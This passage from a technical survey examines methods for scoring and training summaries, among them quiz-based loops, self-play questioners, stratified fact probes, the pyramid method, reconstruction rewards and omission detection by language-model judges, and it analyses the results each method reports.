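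$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_j(a_t) \;\ge\; v - \sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2T}}$$

To get within $a$ of the game's value on every question, the procedure needs

$$T = \frac{\ln K}{2a^2}$$

rounds. For 10,000 questions and $a = 0.1$, that is 461 rounds. A million questions would need only 691, because $K$ enters through its logarithm.

The guarantee holds only if the list of questions is fixed in advance and the reader answers every question in every round, which takes 4.6 million answers over 461 rounds. The writer also has to find the best artifact for the current weights, which a language model can only approximate. If its artifacts fall short of the best weighted score by 0.05 on average, the guarantee weakens by 0.05.

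The result also applies only to an artifact picked at random from the 461. The last artifact may fail some questions completely, as in the example with three facts.

The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. If each of the 10,000 questions needed its own fact and the summary had room for 40, the game's value would be 0.4%, and even a summary that answered no questions would be within ten percentage points of that. Getting within 0.2 points would take more than a million rounds. The method is more useful when many questions depend on the same facts, because a short artifact can then answer a large share of them.

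### Synthetic data that answer a list of queries

Researchers in data privacy use the same idea to publish synthetic records in place of real ones. *A Simple and Practical Algorithm for Differentially Private Data Release* (Hardt, Ligett and McSherry, 2012) describes an algorithm that starts from a list of counting queries, such as how many patients are over 60 and have diabetes. The algorithm first spreads the synthetic data evenly over all possible kinds of record. In each round it looks for the query on which the synthetic data are furthest from the real data, adds random noise to the real answer, and shifts the synthetic data towards that noisy answer.

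If the synthetic data imply 500 diabetic patients over 60 and the noisy measurement is 304, the algorithm lowers the weight of every synthetic record that matches the query. The algorithm weights records rather than questions, so the synthetic data correspond to the writer and the search for the worst query corresponds to the questioner.

The noise provides *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one person's record can change the published result. The noise also limits how closely the synthetic data can fit the queries. More rounds correct more errors, but every round reveals a little about the real records, so under a fixed privacy limit, adding rounds requires more noise in each measurement.

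The accuracy guarantee covers the queries on the list. It extends to other queries only when their answers follow from listed ones. For example, if the list includes counts of diabetic patients over 60 who smoke and of those who don't, the synthetic data will also give the total for the two groups, with an error no larger than the two errors combined. But if no query on the list involves smoking, the synthetic smoking rate could be far from the real one.

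Likewise, a low worst-case error on 10,000 questions for a summary or a set of notes doesn't guarantee a low error on any particular question outside that set. But if the 10,000 are a random sample of users' questions, the earlier worst-case bound limits the average gap to about 0.23 for a 100-token summary.

### SummQ

*Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SummQ, a system in which one group of language models summarizes a long document and another writes a quiz about it. The quiz has ten multiple-choice, ten true-or-false and ten short-answer questions. Reviewer models check both the summary and the quiz against the document. An "examinee" model then answers the quiz using only the summary, and the questions it gets wrong go back to both groups for another round. The process stops when no model reports a problem, or after three rounds.

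In the larger version, three models fill each role. The three writers draft separately, another model merges their drafts, and the writers vote between the merged version and the best single draft. A problem counts if two reviewers report it, but if only one does, the reviewers debate it and vote.

Wang and colleagues don't reward the quiz writers for finding gaps, although they call the arrangement adversarial. They treat a failed question as a problem with the quiz as well as with the summary, and they tell the quiz writers to "avoid trivial or overly detailed content" when revising. This helps keep out trivia, but it also means the loop can end because the quiz writers removed a question about a real omission. The share of correct answers rose from round to round, but the quiz was changing too, so the rise doesn't show how much the summaries improved.

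The quiz did seem to make the summaries better by other measures. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores on film scripts:

| System, using GPT-4o | With quiz | Without quiz |
|---|---|---|
| One model per role | 39.30 | 34.30 |
| Three models per role | 41.58 | 39.49 |

GPT-4o scored 25.78 when it simply wrote a summary, so most of the improvement came from drafting, reviewing and revising. The quiz added less with three models per role, perhaps because the extra reviewers noticed some of the same omissions. Further rounds hardly helped, with scores of 41.58 after three, 41.62 after four and 41.53 after five.

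The quiz questions come from the script rather than the human summary, so this is better evidence than a ROUGE gain from a system whose training questions came from the reference summaries. Length could still explain some of it. Five doctoral students compared summaries of 20 research papers and preferred SummQ's to GPT-4o's 88% of the time. SummQ's summaries averaged 2,084 words, compared with 982 for GPT-4o and 1,450 for o3, another OpenAI model. After GPT-4o shortened SummQ's summaries to an average of 1,573 words, the students' preference for them fell to 65%, and they were still the longest. A 30-question quiz gives a writer many reasons to add material, so a comparison with and without the quiz should hold length constant.

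None of the final tests used questions from outside SummQ. Wang and colleagues used ROUGE, BERTScore, language models as judges and the students' preferences. These measures can show that the summaries improved in general, but not whether a reader could use them to answer questions that SummQ's quiz generators would not have produced.

The paper includes one example, a summary of the film *Good Will Hunting*. SummQ's summary mentions a character's story about his cousin and an injured cat, and the car the hero gets for his birthday. It refers to the hero's "past traumas" but doesn't mention the childhood abuse, which o3's much shorter summary does. A search for gaps could produce a summary that includes minor details but omits the abuse, although one example without its quiz can't show that a question caused this.

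The questions became more evenly spread, from clustering around the beginning and end of the script in the first round to covering more of the middle by the third. The quiz reviewers were instructed to seek this spread, so the instructions may explain it better than the contest with the summary does. SummQ is also expensive, at $14.45 per script for the larger version and $1.95 for the smaller one, compared with $0.18 for a plain summary.

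SummQ prompts its models and doesn't train them, so the quiz writers can't learn from many documents which questions expose gaps, and the summary writers can't learn which questions the quizzes tend to include.

### What happens when the questioner is trained

Research on *self-play* offers evidence about models trained to ask questions. In self-play, one model sets problems and another learns by solving them, so neither needs problems written by people. The comparison with summary writing is limited because the solver usually isn't writing a summary.

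The system closest to note-writing is SESA, which Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Self-Play Meets Skill Evolution*. A challenger uses a search engine to write questions, and a solver tries to answer them with the same search engine and a memory of skills, which are short notes on when a search strategy applies, what to avoid and what to search for. Every ten training steps, if at least 20 suitable failures have accumulated, another model writes new skills from up to 30 of them. The system deletes skills that hurt more often than they help. New skills change which questions the solver gets right, and this changes the challenger's reward and therefore its next questions.

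SESA trains the challenger and the solver, but not the model that writes the skills. The challenger and the memory therefore change together, but SESA does not show what happens when a challenger trains against a writer that is also learning what to keep.

SESA's final tests take their 3,125 questions from a separate source, seven existing benchmarks. With Qwen3-4B, average accuracy was 56.2%, compared with 53.9% for self-play without skills and 53.5% when failures were not converted into new skills. When Fu and colleagues switched off the finished memory at test time, accuracy fell only to 55.7%, so most of the improvement was in the solver's weights rather than the notes. The choice of test questions alone gives each average a standard error of about one point, so the differences are suggestive at best.

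#### Rewarding questions of medium difficulty

A questioner that earned more for every failure would do best with impossible questions. Self-play systems avoid this by rewarding questions that the solver sometimes gets right. If the solver succeeds on a share $p$ of its attempts, SESA gives the challenger $4p(1-p)$, or a penalty if $p$ is 0 or 1. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *π-Play*, use a reward that is highest when exactly one attempt succeeds. With $k$ successes in $n$ attempts, it is $(n-k)/(n-1)$, or zero if all or none succeed. (A separate reward covers the question's format.) With five attempts, the rewards are:

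| Correct attempts | Reward for failures only, $1-p$ | SESA | π-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Penalty | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | Penalty | 0 |

These rewards would work badly in a search for gaps. If a summary leaves out the warning about road salt, the reader will probably fail all five attempts, and the questioner will get nothing for finding the omission. In self-play, a question that nobody answers is often faulty, and it gives GRPO no differences to learn from. With a summary, a developer can distinguish a faulty question from a gap by letting the reader try again with the full report. A suitable reward would be

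$$r = p_{\text{source}} - p_{\text{artifact}}$$

where the two terms are the reader's success rates with the report and with the summary. A question about the missing warning earns 1, because the reader always succeeds with the report and never with the summary. An impossible question earns 0, and so does one that the reader can always guess. Trivia still earns full marks, so the developer would need to weight or limit the questions as well.

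The problem with the medium-difficulty rewards remains even with several drafts of the summary. Suppose the writer produces five drafts and the questioner earns the most for questions that only some of them answer. These questions help train the writer because they separate better drafts from worse ones. But the questioner earns nothing for asking about a fact that every draft omits, so the writer gets no incentive to include it.

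It is also unclear how much the exact shape of the reward matters. Removing SESA's reward shaping lowered average accuracy from 56.2% to 54.0%. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) reports the opposite for the Absolute Zero Reasoner, a self-play system for programming problems. When its questioner's reward was changed to favour problems the solver gets right half the time, final accuracy fell by 2%. The two systems differ in many ways. SESA's reward also penalises impossible questions, and that penalty may matter more than where the reward peaks.

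#### Harder questions, but not always better ones

Questioners learn to generate harder questions during training. Zhang and colleagues took 2,000 questions from their questioner at each of three points in training and gave them all to the same version of the solver. The solver's accuracy was 57.1% on the first set, 51.9% on the second and 45.1% on the third. The untrained model's accuracy fell by a similar proportion, from 27.5% to 22.9%, so the questions seem to have become harder in general, not just for this solver.

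The benefit faded sooner. Qwen3-4B averaged 35.5% accuracy on seven existing benchmarks after the first round of training and 35.7% after both the second and third. A slightly different version of the model gained more, from 37.8% to 39.6%. So rising difficulty is weak evidence that a questioner is still finding new weaknesses.

A questioner can also follow the rules for difficulty without writing a difficult question. In π-Play, each question is supposed to require a set number of linked facts. One example, labelled as needing two facts, asks which country operated the lunar rover Lunokhod 2 and adds a clause about the spacecraft that deployed it. Anyone who knows the country can ignore the clause, which also wrongly connects the rover to the Luna 19 mission. Another example asks which club played its first rugby game against a particular opponent on 13 May 2010. A writer trained on many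 such questions would learn to keep dates and fixtures.

#### Keeping the questions varied

Once a question generator finds a gap that earns reward, it may keep asking about it. *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains one copy of a model to write questions about images and another to answer them, and it penalises this repetition. For each image, software groups questions with similar wording. If a group makes up a share $g$ of the image's questions, each question in it loses $\lambda g$ from its reward.

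Similar wording is only a rough sign that two questions cover the same content. "What is the load limit of the first span?" and "What is the load limit of the second span?" share almost every word, but a bridge engineer needs both answers. "Which bearing has seized?" and "What part can no longer move?" have the same answer, though they share almost no words. For summaries, a penalty based on the facts needed for each answer would work better than one based on wording.

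Chae and colleagues measured variety using *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible outputs. Entropy fell during self-play, though it stayed higher when the model acted as questioner than as solver. Stopping updates to the questioner slowed the fall. Chae and colleagues suggest that the standard system loses variety faster because both roles update the same model, and that it may need an explicit reward for variety.

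#### Wrong answers in the answer key

These systems get the correct answers to their questions in different ways. SESA gives the questioner an answer first and has it search for facts that lead to a question. In π-Play, the questioner starts from a document and writes both the question and the answer. VisPlay has no answer key, so the answering model tries each question several times and the system treats its most common answer as correct.

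VisPlay's method becomes less reliable as the questions get harder. If $c$ is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the questioner's reward before the penalty for repetition is

$$1 - |2c - 1|$$

This is highest when half of the attempts agree. But a model's answers may disagree because the question is difficult, because it is ambiguous or because the image doesn't contain the answer, and the reward is the same in each case. He and colleagues train only on questions with $c$ between 0.25 and 0.75. Over three rounds, the share of correct answers in the key fell from 72% to 61%, as estimated by another language model. Some of that fall is expected as questions get harder, but nearly four in ten answers were wrong by the third round, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no definitive way to check the data.

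Training on these answers still raised the model's accuracy on the first set of questions from 39% to 49%. The benefit of training the questioner is less clear. The larger of two Qwen models averaged 46.1 across the paper's seven benchmarks when an untrained questioner wrote the questions. With a trained questioner, it averaged 44.0 after one round, 41.0 after two and 49.9 after three. The smaller model did better with a trained questioner in every round. The averages given here are simple means of the seven scores, because most of the averages printed in the paper don't match the scores beside them.

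Errors in the answer key would harm a summary more directly. If a questioner misreads "26 tonnes" in the report as "62 tonnes", a writer that revises the summary to pass the question may copy the error into it. A developer who scores summaries has the source, which VisPlay lacks, and can require a supporting passage for every expected answer.

### When the questioner and writer suit each other too well

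A questioner and a writer that train together for long enough may settle on shared conventions. If the questioner starts to take most of its questions from headings and tables, for example, the writer learns to keep what is there and scores rise. Training then does little to push either model toward the inspectors' reasoning in the text between the headings and tables. This is type-level overfitting again, but in both models, so fresh questions from the same questioner won't reveal it.

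The risk of overfitting depends on how the questioner is rewarded. If it shares the writer's reward, or has to revise any question that the summary fails to answer, both models do well when the questions cover only what the summary already contains. Rewarding the questioner for finding gaps counters this, because easy questions then lower its reward. But this reward can't correct for gaps that both models overlook. In VisPlay and π-Play, the questioner and solver start as copies of the same model, so if that model overlooks warnings, both may go on overlooking them.

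Keeping some information from the questioner can reduce direct collusion. SESA hides the solver's skills from the challenger so that solving strategies don't leak into the questions. Hiding a summary from the questioner is harder, because comparing the summary with the report is the quickest way to find what is missing. A compromise is to have one model list the gaps and another write the questions from the report alone, which keeps the summary's wording out of the questions.

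Using different models might also help, but the evidence is weak. In SummQ, a mixture of GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5 raised ROUGE-1 on film scripts from 41.58 with GPT-4o alone to 49.42. But SummQ with only GPT-4.1 reached 49.17, so stronger models may explain most of the gain. The mixture had a clearer lead on ROUGE-L, at 22.90 against 18.98.

A developer can test for shared conventions by training two questioner-writer pairs separately and then swapping the questioners. If each writer scores 80% with its own questioner and 55% with the other, while an untrained writer scores about the same with both, the writer and questioner in each pair have probably adapted to each other. The two pairs could still share a blind spot if they started from the same model, so some of the final questions should come from people who need the report.

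## Probes and rewards built to cover the whole source

People who need the report ask the most realistic questions, but they rarely ask about everything in it. A developer can cover more of the report by listing its contents first and writing the questions from the list. Which parts the score covers then depends less on the question writer's habits. Some training rewards are designed to achieve the same breadth without questions.

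### From a list of facts to a score

The developer starts by splitting the source into small factual units that each make sense alone. The sentence "The north-east bearing has seized because a drain is blocked, and replacing it will cost £40,000" contains three units, which are the state of the bearing, the cause and the cost. The list should also include comparisons, such as how far the safe load falls below the design load, because isolated facts lose the connections between them.

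A language model can split the source into units, but if it omits a warning, no later step will restore it. Developers can record where each unit came from and then look for passages that produced no units.

Next, the developer sorts the units into groups, or *strata*, by section of the report, type of content or both, and draws probes from each group in proportion to its size. Suppose the bridge report's 200 facts fall into five types and there are 60 probes. Summary A contains 40 names and dates, while summary B contains a fifth of the facts of every type. Their expected scores are:

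| Type of content | Facts | Probes | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and dates | 50 | 15 | 80% | 20% |
| Loads and measurements | 60 | 18 | 0% | 20% |
| Causes and reasoning | 40 | 12 | 0% | 20% |
| Costs | 30 | 9 | 0% | 20% |
| Warnings | 20 | 6 | 0% | 20% |
| Whole report | 200 | 60 | 20% | 20% |

The two summaries have the same total, and only the scores for each stratum reveal that A is useless to an engineer.

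Stratified sampling also guarantees that no type goes untested. Twenty probes about randomly chosen facts would miss all the warnings about 11% of the time, whereas a stratified set of twenty always includes two. Even six probes give only a rough estimate for the warnings, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points for summary B. The developer can ask about all 20 warnings instead and then combine the strata so that the extra probes don't distort the total:

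$$S = \sum_h W_h S_h$$

Here $S_h$ is the score on stratum $h$ and $W_h$ is that stratum's share of the total weight. If every fact counts equally, the warnings have a weight of 0.10. If each warning counts five times as much as any other fact, the warnings' weight rises to 0.36, A's total falls to 14%, and B's stays at 20%.

### Weights from several human summaries

Summarisation researchers have weighted small units of content since at least 2004, when Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced the *pyramid method* for scoring summaries by hand. Several people first summarise the same source. Annotators then group phrases that have the same meaning across these summaries and treat each meaning as one content unit. A unit's weight is the number of human summaries that express it. A few units usually appear in every summary and many appear in only one, which gives the method its name.

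A new summary's score is the total weight of its units, divided by the highest total possible with the same number of units. Suppose four engineers summarise the bridge report. All four mention the load limit, three mention the seized bearing, two the repair cost and one the colour of the handrail. A summary that gives the load limit and the cost has a total weight of 4 + 2 = 6. The best pair has 4 + 3 = 7, so the summary scores 86%. It would score 71% if it gave the handrail's colour instead of the cost.

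The weights come from several people's judgement, so one author's habits matter less than they do in a single reference summary. However, the annotation is slow, and a unit that none of the engineers mentioned gets no weight. The warning about road salt could easily be such a unit. A developer could combine the two approaches by giving every unit on the full list a small base weight and adding the pyramid weight to it.

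### Ten articles about one event

In *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries*, Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues (2025) used factual units both to choose the content of summaries and to write them. They worked with DiverseSumm, a benchmark of 245 news stories with ten articles about each. It measures coverage as the share of questions that a summary answers correctly. GPT-4o judged whether the summary answered each question and whether the answer matched the article. In a sample of 100 verdicts, it agreed with human annotators 86.4% of the time on the first judgment and 95.3% on the second.

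The benchmark's own questions covered the source unevenly. Because 78.3% of the stories had three questions or fewer, some articles had none. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o write ten more questions about each article, which gave every story at least 100 questions and made each article a stratum.

Their method has three steps. A language model breaks each article into key points, a statistical procedure selects a varied subset, and the model rewrites that subset as a summary. The procedure, a *determinantal point process*, makes a subset more likely if its members differ from each other. For two key points with similarity $s$, on a scale where 1 means identical, the relative weight is

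$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & s\\ s & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1 - s^2$$

Two near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.9 get a weight of 0.19, and two points with a similarity of 0.1 get 0.99. The table gives coverage on the larger set of questions:

| How the model wrote the summary | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the articles | 26.7% | 48.1% | 42.5% | 21.9% |
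| From all the key points | 25.7% | 46.2% | 41.1% | 23.7% |
| From key points GPT-4o selected | 38.5% | 54.1% | 51.4% | 30.9% |
| From key points the procedure selected | 38.5% | 55.4% | 54.7% | 32.3% |

Splitting the articles into key points did little by itself. Most of the improvement came from adding a separate selection step, and the statistical procedure beat GPT-4o's selection by at most 3.3 points. Summary length did not differ significantly between methods for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama. It did for Claude, which gained the most, so length may explain some of that gain.

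The scores for individual articles also showed a bias that is not visible in the averages. When summarising the articles directly, GPT-4o covered the first ones best and Llama the last ones. Selecting key points first made coverage more even for both models.

If all ten articles report the same death toll, this procedure tries to keep one copy and gives the fact no extra weight for being repeated, whereas the pyramid method treats repetition across human summaries as a sign of importance. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that their selection does not account for how reliable each article is. A false claim in a single article is more likely to be selected because it differs from everything else.

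### Rebuilding a hidden history

Zhang and colleagues trained SumOne without using questions. SumOne is a small model that shortens an AI agent's history while the agent works. It reads the older part of the history, $H$, which the agent is about to lose, and writes a summary $S$. The agent keeps its instructions, its existing memory and its recent turns, together called $C$.

To score the summary, a program divides $H$ into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them at random. A second model, which stays frozen during training, receives the summary, $C$ and the visible blocks, and tries to write out the hidden ones. A judge model then compares each rebuilt block with the original. *Recall*, $r_i$, is the share of the original content that the rebuilt block recovers, and *precision*, $p_i$, is the share of the rebuilt content that the original supports. With $\Omega$ as the set of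 hidden blocks, the reward is

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}(r_i + p_i) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

Suppose the history has 32 blocks and the program hides 16 of them. If average recall is 0.5, average precision is 0.7 and the summary uses half of its maximum length, the reward with $\lambda = 0.1$ is 0.5 + 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.15.

SumOne can't favour the blocks that the program will hide, because it doesn't know which they are and every block is equally likely to be chosen. The length penalty still causes content to be dropped according to the keep-or-drop rule, but no part of the history is worthless to the writer just because nobody thought to ask about it.

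However, the reward undervalues facts that appear more than once in the history. If a fact appears in only one of the 32 blocks, the program hides that block half the time. If it appears in two, the program hides both blocks only about a quarter of the time, and otherwise the second model can read the fact without the summary.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the reward in terms of mutual information. Xu and Raginsky's bound used the mutual information between the artifact and the probes, which should be small. Here the relevant quantity is the information that the summary adds about the hidden blocks, $H_\Omega$, for a reader that already has $C$ and the visible blocks. If $V$ stands for everything such a reader has, the added information is

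$$I = \mathcal{H}(H_\Omega \mid V) - \mathcal{H}(H_\Omega \mid V, S)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy. The first term is the uncertainty about the hidden blocks without the summary, and the second is what remains once someone has read it. The writer can't change the first term, so a more informative summary is one that lowers the second.

SumOne's training uses the judge's marks as a substitute for mutual information, which is probably an advantage. Mutual information gives more weight to details that are harder to predict, whether or not they are useful. A random 40-character hexadecimal code carries 160 bits, while a load limit with 100 plausible values carries fewer than seven. A judge that compares content is unlikely to give the code more than twenty times as much weight as the load limit.

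### Results for SumOne and CoMem

SumOne is Qwen3.5-2B, a general-purpose language model with two billion parameters, after further training on about 5,000 examples of web searches and software work. Zhang and colleagues tested it with a larger Qwen model as the agent. They compared it with the base model, which is Qwen3.5-2B without the further training, and with CoMem, a memory model that learns from an agent's behaviour:

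| What the agent or reader received | DeepSearchQA (web research) | SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | LongMemEval-S (chat memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Recent turns only | 0.16 | 0.46 | – |
| The agent's own summaries | 0.44 | 0.56 | – |
| Summaries by the base model | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| CoMem's summaries | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| SumOne's summaries | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

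On the two agent tests, SumOne scored four points lower than the full history at about a quarter of the cost. With four other agent models on SWE-bench Verified, the loss was four to eight points. On LongMemEval-S it was 30 points, so rewarding broad coverage still lost much of the information needed to answer questions about old chats.

CoMem nearly matched SumOne at software repair but did much worse on chats, where it scored 12 points below even the base model. This looks like type-level overfitting, in which a writer trained on programming work learns to keep only what programmers need. The way CoMem works makes that plausible. (*Beyond Compressing Everything* gives the same name to its question-guided compressor, which is a different system.)

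Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CoMem*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to summarise the histories of coding agents. They first recorded the action $a_t^*$ that an agent took with its full history. The agent then chose an action $\hat a_t$ using only the summary and the last few turns, and the reward was the similarity of the two:

$$R(s) = \text{sim}(\hat a_t,\, a_t^*)$$

A summary therefore gets no reward for including a fact that doesn't affect the agent's next action. If the agent is about to run a test, the reward is the same whether or not the summary mentions the user's preferred coding style.

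The near-tie on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence about how the two rewards compare. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so a two-point difference is about ten tasks, which could be chance. An agent can also solve many of these tasks without any record of its older work. In CoMem's original tests, GLM-4.7 solved 69.0% of tasks with the full history, 59.4% with recent turns alone, 58.3% with summaries from the model that CoMem started from, and 62.7% with CoMem's summaries. Even a perfect summary could therefore add less than ten points to the score with recent turns alone, unless it did better than the full history.

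The low score on chats is also hard to interpret. All the figures in the table come from SumOne's developers, who don't explain how they trained or ran CoMem. The original CoMem started from a different, larger model, so Qwen3.5-2B is not a proper baseline for it. The original also rereads the raw history each time it writes a summary, whereas SumOne's summaries replace the history. If CoMem had to work from its own earlier summaries in this test, it was tested on a task it hadn't been trained for.

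The scores for each type of LongMemEval-S question raise another doubt. The table includes a third trained model, which had the same starting point, data and length charge as SumOne but got its reward from a judge's direct rating of each summary:

| Summaries by | One session | Several sessions | Time | Facts that changed | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
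| CoMem | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Model trained on direct ratings | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| SumOne | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The model trained on direct ratings had almost the same strengths and weaknesses as CoMem, although its reward did not depend on an agent's actions. Both did well on questions about facts that had changed and very badly on questions that combine several sessions. Summaries that give the latest facts and drop older records would produce this pattern, which can apparently arise from more than one kind of reward.

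The comparison with direct ratings is also the better evidence for SumOne's reward, because only the reward differed. The reward for rebuilding hidden blocks gave a total 11 points higher than direct ratings did. SumOne still did worse than the base model on questions about several sessions and about time. Its four-point lead over the base model in the total, 0.47 against 0.43, is uncertain because no weighting of the four question types produces both numbers. The totals may include other questions or contain a mistake.

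CoMem does not seem closely tied to the agent that supplied its reward. GLM-4.7 solved 61.9% of tasks with a version of CoMem trained with a different agent model, compared with 62.7% with a version trained with GLM-4.7 itself. A change of task may matter more. CoMem's developers trained a separate version for web research, and the agent answered 32.0% of questions correctly with it, compared with 28.1% with the full history. If SumOne's developers used the coding version for web research, CoMem's low score there is not surprising.

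### Can mutual information measure an artifact?

SumOne uses mutual information only as an interpretation, but He, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, tried to estimate it for summaries. They took $N$ documents and had a model write $M$ summaries of each. If $z_{ij}$ is summary $j$ of document $x_i$, their estimate is

$$\hat I = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[\log p(z_{ij}\mid x_i) - \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} p(z_{ij}\mid x_l)\Big)\right]$$

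The first term is high if the summary is a likely output for its own document. The second is the average over all $N$ documents, so a vague summary that suits any of them scores close to zero.

The estimate cannot exceed $\log N$, which for 20 documents is about 4.3 bits, just enough to identify which document a summary came from. On LongHealth, a dataset of long patient records, a summary that gave only a patient's name and date of birth could reach this limit while omitting every diagnosis. Several models came close to the limit on LongHealth and on a set of financial reports.

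The estimate is also a poor measure of accuracy within a summary. He and colleagues found that 36.3% of the summaries' failures contained a wrong answer. One summary dated a patient's first heart disease to October 1995 instead of 1989. It also named him and described his kidney transplant, so it would still be far more likely as a summary of his record than of anyone else's.

He and colleagues conclude that mutual information strongly predicts how well a second model can work from a summary. The correlation they highlight is −0.84, or 71% of the variation, but it is with perplexity on web pages, not the share of correct answers. For LongHealth, they fitted curves in which the error rate falls as the information per token rises. Once the information reaches its limit, however, this ratio depends only on length, and larger models wrote summaries that were both shorter and better. The trend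 could therefore reflect the larger models' general ability. On the question-answering sets, the summariser was also given the question in advance, so the results don't show how well the estimate would rank summaries written without it.

A low estimate can still reveal summaries that are too generic to be useful. Using the estimate as a training reward would be risky, because a writer could raise it by adding identifying details.

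### Does full coverage waste space on trivia?

One objection to these methods is that a short text shouldn't cover everything equally. In the earlier example, a few of the bridge report's facts account for half of users' questions, so a summary that covers the report evenly answers far fewer questions than the best one. SumOne's reward has the same weakness, since it counts a block that lists file names as much as one that records why the agent abandoned a plan. *Beyond Compressing Everything* argues more generally that the same passage can be critical evidence for one question and background for another, so a compressor needs a way to determine what to preserve.

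With texts compressed to a thirty-second of their length, its question-guided compressor averaged 54.7% on four question-answering sets, while PISCO, which doesn't see the question, averaged 51.3%. The two systems differ in other ways, so the 3.4-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the question, but it suggests that a compressor can work without the question and score only modestly lower.

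Developers can also cover the whole source without giving everything equal weight. Padmakumar and colleagues added relevance to their selection procedure by multiplying each similarity by the relevance scores of both key points. For two points with relevance $r_1$ and $r_2$ and similarity $s$, the pair's weight becomes $r_1^2 r_2^2(1-s^2)$, so halving one point's relevance cuts the weight to a quarter. They tested this using GPT-4o's descriptions of what different users might want to know. Coverage of the relevant questions was 1.8 to 3.7 points higher than with selection for variety alone. SumOne's reward doesn't depend on importance, but its instructions set some priorities by calling for sections on constraints, decisions and risks.

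A summary can sometimes cover more kinds of facts without answering fewer questions. In the same example, the important facts fill only half of the best summary. The other facts are all equally useful, so the developer can spread the remaining space across causes, costs and measurements.

The argument for broad coverage is strongest when the writer can't know what people will need and the source won't be available later. *MemoryTax* (2026) compared memory systems with readers and writers of different strengths and found that a stronger reader did not recover what a weaker writer had left out. It tested only one LoCoMo conversation, but He and colleagues found something similar on patient records. Increasing the size of the model that wrote the summaries from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy by 60%, while increasing the size of the model that read them from 70 billion to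 405 billion raised it by at most 12%.

*MemoryTax* instead concludes from its results that a strong model should keep the raw record and search it when a question arrives. Nobody then has to decide in advance what counts as trivia. But this works only if someone can afford to store the record and is allowed to keep it, and if the search finds the right passage.

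## Finding silent omissions in a finished text

If the bridge summary gives the safe load as 62 tonnes, a reviewer can check the report and see that it should be 26. But if the summary leaves out a warning about road salt, nothing in the summary points to the omission. To notice it, the reviewer has to start from the report, decide what the summary needs to include, and look for each item. Deciding what to include takes the most judgement, because a one-page summary has to leave out most of a twenty-page report, and some details, such as the colour of the handrail, don't matter.

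### Judges notice additions more than gaps

Language models also have trouble finding omissions, even with the original beside the edited text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then asked models to list the missing lines. The best model averaged an F1 score of 71%. When the researchers inserted lines into the poems instead, the three models they tested found almost all of the added lines. Newer models may do better.

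A similar gap still appears in more recent work on clinical notes, where the judge has to compare meaning rather than exact lines. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of notes, each with one complete note and one containing a single planted error. Eight versions of a language-model judge gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where 50% is chance. Telling the judge to look for missing information, or asking it eight times, helped very little.

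Listing the facts in the consultation first and then looking for each one in the note worked better:

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps for listing and checking | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that does both | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best method missed more than six in ten of the flawed notes. Its advantage over the eight judges also comes partly from extra computation, because it could reason at length and they could not. The lead author works for a company that sells evaluation tools. In a study of AI-drafted patient messages that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians also missed most planted errors, catching only a quarter to a third, but they caught omissions about as often as false statements.

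### Changing one fact in the source

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) looks for omissions without searching the summary for the fact. It changes one fact in the source, keeps the summary fixed, and measures how much the summary's probability under a language model falls. If the safe load in a source report is changed from 26 to 31 tonnes, a summary that gives it as 26 should become less probable, while the probability of one that never mentions the load should stay about the same.

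For a summary $S$ of $T$ tokens and a source $X$, they compute the average log-probability per token:

$$\ell(S \mid X) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(s_t \mid X, s_{<t})$$

If $X'$ is the source with the changed fact, the summary's dependence on the fact is

$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X')$$

A small $\Delta$ suggests an omission. The full method averages $\Delta$ over up to three different changes to the same fact.

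Suppose the token "26" has a probability of 0.9 with the original report and 0.01 with the changed one, and no other token's probability changes. Its log-probability falls by 4.5, so $\Delta$ is 0.15 for a summary of 30 tokens but only 0.0075 for one of 600. A threshold that works for short summaries would therefore fail on long ones.

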